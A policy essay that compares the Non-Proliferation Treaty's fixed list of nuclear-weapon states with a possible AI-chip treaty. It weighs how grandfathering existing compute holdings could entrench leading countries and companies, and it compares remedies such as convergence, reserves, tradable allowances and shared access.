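A treaty could specify which countries may hold large numbers of old chips without limiting how many each may keep. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, does this for nuclear weapons. Article IX(3), in the full text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state and must promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

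### A status without a number

Article IX(3) classifies countries but sets no limit on their arsenals. Article I forbids the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other countries get them, but it doesn't stop them from building more for themselves. The Soviet Union kept the same status under the treaty while its stockpile grew, by common estimates, from about 8,000 warheads in 1967 to about 40,000 in 1986.

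Limits on the number of weapons came from separate treaties. The last one between the United States and Russia, New START, expired in February 2026. The president of the UN General Assembly said this left their long-range arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972 (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026). If a chip treaty recognised country A on the same terms as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, A's stock could grow from 10 million H100-equivalents to nearly 68 million in two years without breaking any rule.

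The NPT's inspection rules are just as uneven. Each non-nuclear member must negotiate an agreement that lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all of that member's nuclear material. The treaty doesn't require the five to declare anything, though all of them have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspection. A chip treaty that copied these rules would require detailed declarations from countries with few chips and none from A.

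### Countries on either side of the date

| Country | First declared nuclear test | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain | 1945, 1949, 1952 | Recognised, members since 1970 |
| France, China | 1960, 1964 | Recognised, joined in 1992 |
| India, Pakistan | 1974, 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined as non-nuclear in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
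| Israel | None | Never joined |
| South Africa | None | Joined as non-nuclear in 1991, after dismantling its weapons |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | None of their own | Joined as non-nuclear in 1993 and 1994 |

China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and India in May 1974, so any cutoff date in the nine and a half years between them would have left the same five countries as recognised holders. The treaty's cutoff had already passed when the United States and the Soviet Union presented the draft containing it in August 1967, so no country could rush to test a bomb in time.

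India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, but the treaty covers every nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose. India could join as a nuclear-weapon state only if the members amended the treaty. An amendment needs a majority of all members, currently at least 96 of 191, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board. Any one of the five can therefore block the recognition of another nuclear-weapon state.

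Israel probably had its first usable bombs around the time of the June 1967 war, but it has never confirmed having any. Even a secret bomb built before the cutoff wouldn't have counted, because the definition requires an explosion as well. As a result, the negotiators didn't have to judge what countries were hiding, but the treaty has no category for a country that most experts consider nuclear-armed.

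South Africa voted for the treaty text at the United Nations in 1968, but didn't join and later built six nuclear bombs. It took them apart before joining in 1991 and did not reveal them until 1993. IAEA inspectors then had to use old production records to check that no weapons material was missing, much as chip inspectors would have to use delivery records.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Kazakhstan had the site of the first Soviet nuclear test. Russia alone inherited the Soviet Union's recognised status, and the other three promised in 1992 to join the treaty without it. By the end of 1996 they had sent all the warheads to Russia. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised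 to respect Ukraine's borders, but Russia broke its promise in 2014. A government asked to give up chips in return for promises might well cite Ukraine's experience.

### What the other countries received

Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members that have the technology must also help others use it, with particular attention to developing countries. Under Article VI, all members undertake to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but the article sets no deadline or numerical target. In a non-binding 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice said the article includes a duty to conclude these negotiations.

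The treaty also provided for a conference after five years to review how well it was working, and let a majority of members call another every five years after that. Most importantly, it wasn't permanent at first. Article X required a conference after 25 years, at which a majority would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

On 11 May 1995, the treaty's members extended it indefinitely. As part of the same deal, they agreed on stronger reviews, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. But the non-nuclear countries lost the power to refuse a renewal. If the members had chosen 25-year periods instead, the five recognised nuclear states would have needed the non-nuclear countries' votes again in 2020.

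India had objected from the start. It was one of 21 countries that abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4 in 1968, IAEA records show. Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister in 1998, called the system "nuclear apartheid". India later got much of what Article IV offers without giving up its weapons. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that control most nuclear exports, allowed its members to sell civilian nuclear technology to India. Countries that had given up the bomb to get the same access had some reason to feel cheated.

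Other governments responded to the inequality by writing a treaty without a privileged group. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, bans possession for every member, and a nuclear-armed country that joins must destroy its weapons. It has 75 members and another 26 signatories. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined, so the treaty hasn't removed any warheads. *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026) reports that the treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with nine decisions adopted by consensus.

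### The failed review of 2026

The NPT's review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. The United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

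The changes to the draft matter more for the question of permanent status. An early version included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The final version no longer contained that principle or the criticism of countries that were expanding or modernising their arsenals, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Flatoff and Kimball found that the five, despite their quarrels, had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments.

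Experts disagree about how much the failure reveals. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue, which suggests the bargain itself may be in better shape than the conferences. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also treats Iran as the main cause, but argues that something else might have broken the talks anyway. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* sees a deeper problem, which is that governments increasingly treat the duty not to acquire weapons and the duty to disarm as separate instead of as parts of one deal.

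The treaty remains in force, and the conference's failure did not change any member's duties. But members can leave with three months' notice, and by November Iran's parliament was debating whether to do so, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

### Fewer nuclear states, or a permanent privilege

Defenders of the NPT point to how few countries have the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have it in the 1970s, but nine have it today. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, credits the treaty and related agreements with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. These forecasts are weak evidence for the treaty's effect, because they may have been too high and because the United States also protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, and pressed South Korea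 and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes. A 2016 statistical study by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu provides better evidence. It found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after allowing for the fact that countries with little interest in the bomb were more likely to join.

That finding concerns the treaty as a whole, and the effect of the date alone is harder to isolate. If the definition had covered any country that had ever tested a bomb, India, Pakistan and North Korea could all have claimed recognised status, and South Africa would have had a reason to test before it joined. The fixed date removed that reward, but it didn't stop the three countries that were willing to build a bomb without recognition.

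The five recognised holders still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after the treaty took effect. Kimball (2026) argues in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of them can credibly claim to be meeting their disarmament duty under Article VI. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but the president of the General Assembly expects the total to grow. The holders made most of the cuts through agreements between Washington and Moscow or by their own choice, so it is hard to say how much Article VI contributed.

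The evidence supports both sides, since a rule can keep newcomers out and also protect the countries already in. The date alone didn't make the inequality permanent, because the treaty could have given the same five countries a recognised status that expired after 25 years, or a schedule of cuts. Instead, it made disarmament depend on future negotiations, and in 1995 the other members gave up their best means of pressing for those negotiations.

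### A closed list for AI chips

The equivalent for AI would be a fixed list of countries allowed to have large clusters of chips. The closest any government has come is probably the unenforced US chip import caps of January 2025, which exempted 18 allies. But the US chose those countries for their friendly relations with it, not because they already had chips.

Belfield describes his Secure Chips Agreement as a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI, but its list of approved importers would stay open. A country could import advanced chips once an international agency had certified its rules for developing the most powerful AI models, however late it applied. The agency would also help countries share the benefits of AI, much as Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty provides for nuclear energy. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type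 of export-controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments could therefore enforce a list of approved importers more easily for chips than for nuclear equipment, at least while that concentration lasts. In another of his scenarios, which is closer to a closed club, the United States and its allies train the most powerful models in a joint project.

Scher and colleagues don't give any country a right to unmonitored clusters. Their monitoring rules would apply to the United States and China too, but seats on the treaty's Executive Council would give those two more power over how the treaty works. The council could later admit other countries. Scher and colleagues defend this extra power by saying it reflects which countries matter most to any AI agreement.

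A closed list would also be harder to draw up for chips than for bombs. A country either has exploded a nuclear device or hasn't, whereas chip holdings are a matter of degree. Other governments can also usually detect a nuclear explosion from abroad. Suppose a treaty recognises every country with at least 1 million H100-equivalents on the cutoff date. At signature, country A has 10 million, B has 1 million, C has 700,000 and D has 400,000, and all four stocks grow 2.6-fold a year.

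| Cutoff date | Recognised holders |
|---|---|
| Six months before signature | A |
| Signature | A and B |
| Six months after | A, B and C |
| One year after | A, B, C and D |

Setting the nuclear cutoff several years later would not have added any recognised holders, but in the chip example each six-month delay adds a country. Countries C and D would have strong reasons to delay the date or buy chips quickly. With a 5 percent error in the count, inspectors couldn't be sure whether country B qualified at signature. Companies in countries that missed the threshold might move to countries that had passed it.

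Drafters could look for an equivalent of a nuclear test, such as training an AI model with more than a certain amount of computation. But that amount would be another arbitrary threshold, and a company can train a model without anyone abroad noticing.

Nuclear capability also comes in degrees, since a country can have enough enriched uranium for a bomb without having built one. The NPT's negotiators avoided judging those degrees by recognising only countries that had exploded a device. Chip negotiators have less need for a sharp line because they can set a separate limit for each country. Country B could have a limit of 2 million H100-equivalents and later get 3 million, whereas the NPT had no status for India between full recognition and giving up the bomb.

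## Whether counting from current holdings entrenches the leaders

Even if each country gets its own limit, negotiators will probably start from what it already holds. One complaint is that this rewards whoever bought the most chips before the treaty. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5 percent, and their share had been falling, although this estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

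### Owners, users and host countries

OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost nothing to grandfather if the treaty counted chips by owner, because they rent nearly all the computing power they use. The table gives holdings and use around the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. Most figures come from Epoch AI. The figure for Chinese use comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, including smuggled chips and foreign cloud services.

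| | Owns | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 1.6 (its lab DeepMind only) |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.0 (its main AI lab only) |
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.2 |
| Chinese companies | About 1.0 | 2.8 |

Counting by user would therefore help OpenAI, Anthropic and China, while counting by owner would help the big cloud companies. But users who rent chips would have to keep their leases for those chips to count toward their baselines. Renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60 percent to China's computing power, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026). Six months later the US government restricted such rentals. If a treaty counted chips by user, one country could shrink a rival's baseline by blocking the rival's rentals before the cutoff date.

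Counting chips by host country would benefit different countries. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, so a country such as Malaysia could receive an allowance for chips that foreign companies had paid for.

### The entrenchment argument

The case against counting from current holdings has four premises:

1. Holdings are very unequal on the cutoff date.
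2. Grandfathering turns those holdings into rights.
3. The cap makes the rights scarce.
4. Computing power decides who leads in AI.

If all four premises are true, whoever is ahead on the cutoff date stays ahead because of when the treaty happened to arrive. The first premise is plainly true, although positions change quickly. OpenAI's computing power, for example, grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

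Whether counting from current holdings entrenches the leaders depends partly on what the treaty exempts. A lasting allowance would give them a continuing right, while an exemption for a particular chip would end when that chip does. Under a tight cap, though, even exempt chips would matter for longer, because new chips could not swamp them as they do now. By January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). With no cap, hypothetical country A's 10 million legacy H100-equivalents would make up only about 6 percent of its stock after three years.

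Better software makes the third premise less severe, because developers can do more with the same chips, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose software improvements triple what a chip can do each year. With no cap, country B's chip stock also grows 2.6-fold a year, so its effective computing power grows 7.8-fold a year and reaches A's starting level in about 13 months. Under a freeze, B gains only from better software and needs about 25 months. A's lead stays at ten to one in both cases, but the freeze puts B nearly twice as many months behind.

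The fourth premise is the weakest. Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power, yet Chinese models tend to match the best American ones some months later, according to AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*. Rented and smuggled chips may explain part of this, as may distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Fudan University reports that Anthropic warned in May 2026 that such chips and distillation together could narrow China's gap to a few months. Among American companies, too, more computing power doesn't always mean better models. Google owns the most, but in May 2026 Epoch AI thought Google DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in AI agents that write code.

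A severe chip shortage does seem to slow AI development. In July 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described a shrinking gap between US and Chinese models. By late November, after Washington had tightened its chip rules, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put China's possible lag at up to nine months. *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Tencent had delayed its next model and that Alibaba did not expect its cloud business to regain its previous pace of growth until 2028.

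A country that copies a good model also needs chips to run it. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that China's policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy, not to build artificial general intelligence. If so, a low limit could hurt China even if its best model were as good as America's, because serving more people and businesses takes more chips.

Another objection is that the gap may widen without a treaty. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Suppose A's stock grows 2.6-fold a year and B's 1.5-fold. After two years A has 67.6 million H100-equivalents and B has 2.25 million, a ratio of 30 to 1, whereas a freeze would have kept it at 10 to 1. B would reply that it grows slowly largely because of A's export rules, so A is offering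 relief from a problem it helped create. That is a fair reply, but B would still be better off with the freeze unless A lifted those rules.

The entrenchment argument is strong against a lasting allowance under a tight cap, but much weaker against exemptions that last only as long as the exempted chips, or against a cap that leaves B room for several years of growth.

### Two countries that both want to lead

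In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a deal on the pace of AI development that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get an agreement that binds both countries. In another essay, they explain that second place is frightening because a country could face annihilation if it went to war with a rival whose AI gave it unassailable military dominance.

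In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who thought that supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to preserve American dominance. The experts had some grounds for this view, since Amodei, in his plan for a slowdown, asked Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the hostile Chinese response to the plan.

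These positions leave room for a deal, even though two countries can't both be first, because Goldstein and Salib's claim is about *permanent* second place. A treaty could let A stay ahead for several years and set a date for equality, much as the US Senate accepted an unequal missile freeze in 1972 while asking for equal numbers next time. B would worry that A would withdraw just before that date, so it would want the gap to shrink every year.

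A higher limit also wouldn't help China if it couldn't get the chips to fill it. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so those orders were roughly twice what Epoch AI estimated Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Export policy could therefore affect China's position more than the treaty's formula. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a US government torn between making deals with China and enforcing its chip controls strictly. Any treaty that let B catch up would require the US to choose deals over strict enforcement, at least for the chips within B's limit.

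### New companies and their landlords

The leading companies may pull further ahead with or without a treaty. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chip capacity at the end of 2025. If their computing power grew a third faster than the world total, which includes their own, they would use about 80 percent within five years.

A treaty that counted chips by user would give OpenAI and Anthropic an allowance and a start-up none. Counting by owner would be better for a start-up, which could rent chips as those two companies do without needing its own allowance. But it would also give cloud companies more power over their customers. Google, for example, would hold the allowance for chips that Anthropic uses to compete with Google DeepMind, and could decide to keep those chips for itself.

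Rivals do rent computing capacity to each other if the price is high enough. Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Few start-ups could pay that. Rental prices had already risen about 30 percent by May 2026 because supply was tight, and under a cap the cloud companies couldn't buy more chips to ease the shortage. Access to hardware sets the baseline for what a developer can do, as Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* points out.

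Competition law would probably help only a little. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court took a narrow view of when a company must share its facilities with a rival. European courts have also set a high bar since *Bronner* (1998), under which the rival must show that it cannot manage without access and that a refusal would eliminate it as a competitor. A start-up that could rent from any of five large cloud companies would struggle to prove either. The treaty, or the national law that implements it, should therefore state the duty to share explicitly. It could require any company with a large exempt stock to rent, say, a tenth of it to outsiders on the terms it offers its biggest customers.

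Airport take-off slots are a precedent. Under EU rules dating from 1993, an airline generally keeps a slot if it used that slot at least 80 percent of the time in the previous season, and newcomers get priority for half of the slots that become free. The priority helps newcomers enter, but the 80 percent rule has also led airlines to fly nearly empty planes to keep their slots. A similar use requirement for chips could lead owners to run pointless computations, which inspectors would find harder to detect than nearly empty planes.

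Existing companies could profit greatly from a cap. If it raised the rental price of an H100-equivalent by $1 an hour, a company renting out 1 million exempt H100-equivalents around the clock would earn an extra $8.8 billion a year. The company would also spend less on expansion. Epoch AI reports that investment in data centres and equipment now takes up most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits, and Continuations argues that a joint slowdown would let revenue catch up with spending. Companies that would gain this much don't also need free allowances to persuade them to accept a cap.

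### Whether past use creates a right

Philosophers have debated grandfathering mainly for greenhouse gas emissions, and most dislike it. Kamminga (2020), in *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics*, quotes the philosopher Simon Caney's objections that giving countries permits in proportion to their past emissions would keep poor countries poor and would reward polluters for causing the problem. Darrel Moellendorf objects that grandfathering entitles countries to emit a lot simply because they always have.

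The best-known defence is Bovens's *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011). John Locke thought people could come to own common land by working it, provided they wasted nothing and left "enough and as good" for others. Bovens applies this to the atmosphere, arguing that early factories used a little of its capacity to absorb gases and harmed nobody. Once further use would do harm, he argues, the world should have closed the commons to new claims and respected existing ones, at least at first. He compares this to a lake that becomes crowded with boats. The authorities license the existing boats and issue no more licences, so a newcomer has to buy a licence from an owner.

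Bovens doesn't think the rich countries' advantage should last. A newcomer who can't get a boat licence can find another hobby, but a country that can't industrialise stays poor. He also draws on Robert Nozick's example of an owner whose well is the only one in a desert that hasn't run dry. The owner has a better claim to profit from the shortage if careful management saved the well than if luck did, and that claim weakens as the well passes to heirs. Bovens supports permits that start unequal and steadily converge.

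Some of this carries over to chips, since their owners bought them lawfully, which gives them a stronger claim than using the air for free would. But a treaty that grandfathers chips also gives their owners a share of a limited total, and buying a chip doesn't obviously create a right to that share. Chinese companies also tried to buy more chips and were stopped by US rules, so it's hard to say that American buyers met Locke's condition of leaving enough and as good for others. Bovens's argument works better against a country that could have bought chips and chose not to.

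The date of purchase is another difficulty. Bovens respects investments made before further use became harmful, whether or not anyone knew it had. People disagree about when, or whether, adding more AI chips became dangerous. But most of A's stock is less than a year old at signature, so much of it could have been bought after any such cutoff.

In *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, Knight (2013) makes the more modest case that past emissions matter only because people who depend on them suffer more from a cut. Suppose two equally rich countries emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must cut their combined emissions to 10. Giving each 5 tonnes would put the whole burden on the first, so Knight suggests something like 6 and 4. He treats past emissions as one reason among several, and would give a poor country more than either of these countries if it needed more.

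On this view, A deserves some extra allowance for the chips that its hospitals, businesses and households rely on, but those chips are only part of its stock. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training, and few members of the public would suffer directly if that work slowed down. The dependence is also recent, since a cut to 3.85 million H100-equivalents would take A back only to what it had a year earlier.

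Knight also answers an objection from the philosopher Axel Gosseries, who would deny compensation to people who should have seen that the old rules were obviously illegitimate. Men who lose promotions when an employer stops discriminating against women, for example, can't ask the women to compensate them. Knight replies that the men who lose most might still have a claim on the men who lose least. Most chip buyers have an easier answer because their purchases weren't obviously illegitimate, though buyers of smuggled chips can't say the same.

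The philosopher Rudolf Schuessler, in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (2017), rejects Bovens's argument and treats the discovery of global warming as bad luck for countries that already depended on fossil fuels. In his view, they deserve time to adjust but no permanent privilege, which for chips supports a phase-down. Kamminga, who also defends grandfathering, argues that societies earn a claim to resources by turning them into something useful, as Western countries did with coal and oil. If so, the best claim to computing power may belong to the countries that design and make chips, such as Taiwan, rather than to whoever bought the most.

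The better arguments support a temporary advantage, mainly for chips that people already depend on or that their owners bought before they had any warning of a limit, but none of them supports a lasting tenfold advantage.

### What latecomers could get instead

Suppose the treaty fixes the total for A and B at 11 million H100-equivalents, the amount they hold at signature. The table compares several ways of dividing that total, in millions, using the earlier purchase prices of $17,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent. The allowance price is invented.

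| Remedy | A | B | Cost to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 10 | 1 | None |
| Equal caps at once | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 million removed, worth $77 billion to $113 billion |
| Convergence over five years | 10 falling to 5.5 | 1 rising to 5.5 | The same reduction, spread over five years |
| Reserve for newcomers, all given to B | 9 | 2 | 1 million removed, worth $17 billion to $25 billion |
| Equal allowances, with B selling its surplus at $2,000 a year each | 10 | 1 | $9 billion a year |
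| Shared access | Owns 10, uses 8 | Owns 1, uses 3 | The use of 2 million |

**Equal caps** are the simplest way to avoid entrenching the leader, but they are also the hardest option for A to accept. A might still sign if it expected B to overtake it, or if it feared an unlimited race more than equality. Signing would also save A money, because without a treaty it would add 16 million H100-equivalents in the next year at a cost of $272 billion to $400 billion, far more than the value of the chips it would give up. The net saving would be smaller, since the new chips would presumably have earned some return.

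**Gradual convergence** also ends in equal caps, but with less disruption. If A's limit falls by 900,000 chips at the end of each year, A has 41 million chip-years of computing over the five years, compared with 27.5 million under equal caps from the start. If owners retire chips at six years old, 3.85 million of A's legacy chips will have been retired by the end, so the final limit makes A give up only about 650,000 that it would still be using. The schedule should be in the original treaty. Non-nuclear countries lost their best leverage over disarmament when they made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent without a disarmament schedule.

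A reserve takes little from A, which still has more than four times as many chips as B. It works best for countries that are far behind and want enough chips for their own hospitals and universities. A reserve of 1 million chips could give ten such countries 100,000 each. Europe's experience with free permits for new plants suggests giving newcomers the same terms whatever chips they choose, so that the reserve doesn't favour wasteful ones.

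**Tradable allowances** can be divided fairly without changing where the chips are. Caney's *Just Emissions* makes the same point about greenhouse gases, that a fair division of permits isn't the same as a fair division of emissions once countries can trade. If A and B each get allowances for 5.5 million chips, A can buy 4.5 million allowances from B and keep all its chips. An auction of all 11 million allowances would have the same result if the two countries split the proceeds equally. A would pay $20 billion, B would pay $2 billion, and each would get $11 billion back.

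A might like this option best, since A would keep its chips and its lead for $9 billion a year. But because A keeps its lead, the option doesn't address China's objection, which is about coming second, not money. With only two traders, either one could move the price, so the market might not work as smoothly as the one for acid rain permits. B might refuse to sell for military reasons, or A might buy up allowances to keep B small. Drafters could limit how many allowances one country may buy from another. Auctions make more sense within a country. A's government could sell its 10 million allowances to companies for $20 billion a year, which would recover some of the windfall and give start-ups a chance to bid.

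**Shared access** lets A keep its chips while B's companies use some of them. At the September 2026 rental price of $3.28 an hour, giving B free use of 2 million H100-equivalents would cost A about $57 billion a year in lost rent. If B paid the market price, A would lose much less. But A could cut B off in a dispute, as Washington's rule of November 2026 showed. B would therefore want some of the chips in a neutral country or under joint control. Goldstein and Salib go further and propose that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI lab.

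Smaller countries could share computing power with each other. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could probably train frontier models in the next few years if they pooled theirs. A treaty would have to let these countries combine their limits, and A might object to a new competitor. A has more reason to accept sharing with B, because B's work would run on machines that A's inspectors could already visit.
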